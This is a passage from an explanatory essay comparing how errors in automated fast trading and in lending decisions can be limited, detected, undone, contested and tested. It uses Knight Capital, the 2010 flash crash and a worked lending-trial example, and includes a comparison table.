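Some control is easier in finance because money can be counted. A firm can decide in advance how much it is willing to lose and have software stop trading at that amount, which an army cannot do with civilian lives. This works best when the firm that sets the limit also bears the loss. Knight Capital bore most of its own trading loss in 2012, but in the 2010 flash crash, some of the worst prices went to small investors whose sell orders triggered automatically as prices fell.

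Exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced a trial of new procedures for this in September 2010 (WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*). But cancelling a trade may only move the loss to another trader. If the purchase is cancelled after someone has bought a share at a very low price and resold it, they have to buy another at the normal price.

The FCA used records to reconstruct Citigroup's error almost to the second. Such records help people prevent the next failure, but Knight's staff had 97 relevant emails and didn't read them in time. Records also help only people who can see them, and Kirilenko and colleagues report that the US futures regulator cut off academic access to the relevant data after the team published its first results.

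| Question | Fast trading | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| How much time is there to intervene? | Almost none for one order, and minutes for a whole program | Usually hours or days |
| Do errors come to light? | Large losses do, but collusion may not | Defaults do, often after months, but mistaken refusals do not |
| Can the decision be undone? | Often, at a cost | A lender can reconsider a refusal, but may not recover money it has lent |
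| Does an adversary exploit the system? | Yes, rivals look for predictable programs | Sometimes, when applicants or dealers give false information |
| Can the affected person contest it? | Firms can ask an exchange to cancel a trade, but few investors would recognise collusion | Often, because American lenders must give reasons for a refusal and applicants can correct their records |
| Can trials be run? | Firms can use simulations and small orders, but can't rerun a market crash | Yes, with real applicants |

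Lenders can even discover some of their mistaken refusals. Suppose a lender makes $500 loans to 1,000 randomly chosen applicants whom its model would have refused. If 30% repay nothing and the rest repay in full, the lender loses $150,000 before interest and learns that refusing the other 70% would have been a mistake. A parole board could run a similar trial, but it could not limit the possible harm to a known sum of money.
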